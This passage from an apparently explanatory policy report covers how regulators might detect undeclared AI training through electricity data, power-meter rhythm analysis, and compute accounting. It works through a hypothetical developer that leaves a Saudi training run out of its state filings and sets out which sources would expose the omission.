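Parshall is more optimistic about detecting small sites in the United States. He calculates that even 16 chips with cooling would use about as much electricity as 20 American homes. If they had their own meter, they would stand out because their use hardly changes between day and night. Only 6 of 796 larger buildings in one set of measurements had such steady use. Chips behind a factory's meter would not show up this way, so inspectors would have to visit places that might house them. In many of his scenarios, this would take roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out now. The method needs data from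 electricity companies, and for a site in Riyadh that data would have to come from Saudi Arabia.

A power meter at the data centre can detect training itself. During training, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Power use has no such steady rhythm when chips answer users' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even when its speed changes.

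In simulations, the method recognised at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data when the operator did not try to hide them. Its false-alarm rate was 1 percent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre doing no large training runs would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a longer period, which cut false alarms to about one site in a thousand. Against the most effective hiding strategy they found, the combined test still caught 87 percent of runs within a day. In small-scale experiments, that strategy nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

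Nobody has tested the method on a real data centre's meter. Other repetitive computing work can trigger a false detection, and a large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in power use. If the site has permission to do some training, the method also can't easily identify which run it has detected or how large the run is. In a Saudi hub with many customers, it might show only that someone was training a model.

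### A run left out of the reports

Suppose the California company has an office in Manhattan, where a team does some of the post-training on all its models. It registers in New York on time. Its summaries to both states describe two internal models trained in Texas and omit the one it trained in the Saudi zone and now uses in San Francisco.

| Source | What the regulator would see | Would it expose the omission? |
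|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company, its owners and its contacts | No |
| Advance notice | Nothing, because neither state requires it | No |
| Quarterly summaries | The two Texas models | No, because both states receive the same account |
| Incident report | Nothing, unless the model causes serious harm | Only afterwards |
| Employee | The run, perhaps with documents | Yes |
| Saudi operator's records | About 83 million chip-hours billed to the company | Yes, if the operator shares them |
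| Chip records | 100,000 chips and their Saudi owner | No, but they show whom to ask |
| Satellite images | A large data centre | No |
| Power meter at the site | About five weeks of training | Not alone, because the customer is unknown |

Only the employee and the operator can connect the run to this company. The company's accounts probably wouldn't show the connection, because $170 million is less than 6 percent of a $3 billion research budget and could be included in a general line for computing.

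A regulator that knew the company's total computing use could check whether its declared models and services accounted for all of it. If the company bought 600 million chip-hours in a year and had declared models and services that used 517 million, the remaining 83 million would match the Saudi run. Neither state requires companies to report their total computing use, although Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they divide up their computation.

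The company could explain the gap on paper by saying that the Saudi chips only answered customers' requests. A power meter would then be more useful, because the regulator could test that specific claim. Five weeks of power use in the steady rhythm of training would contradict it.
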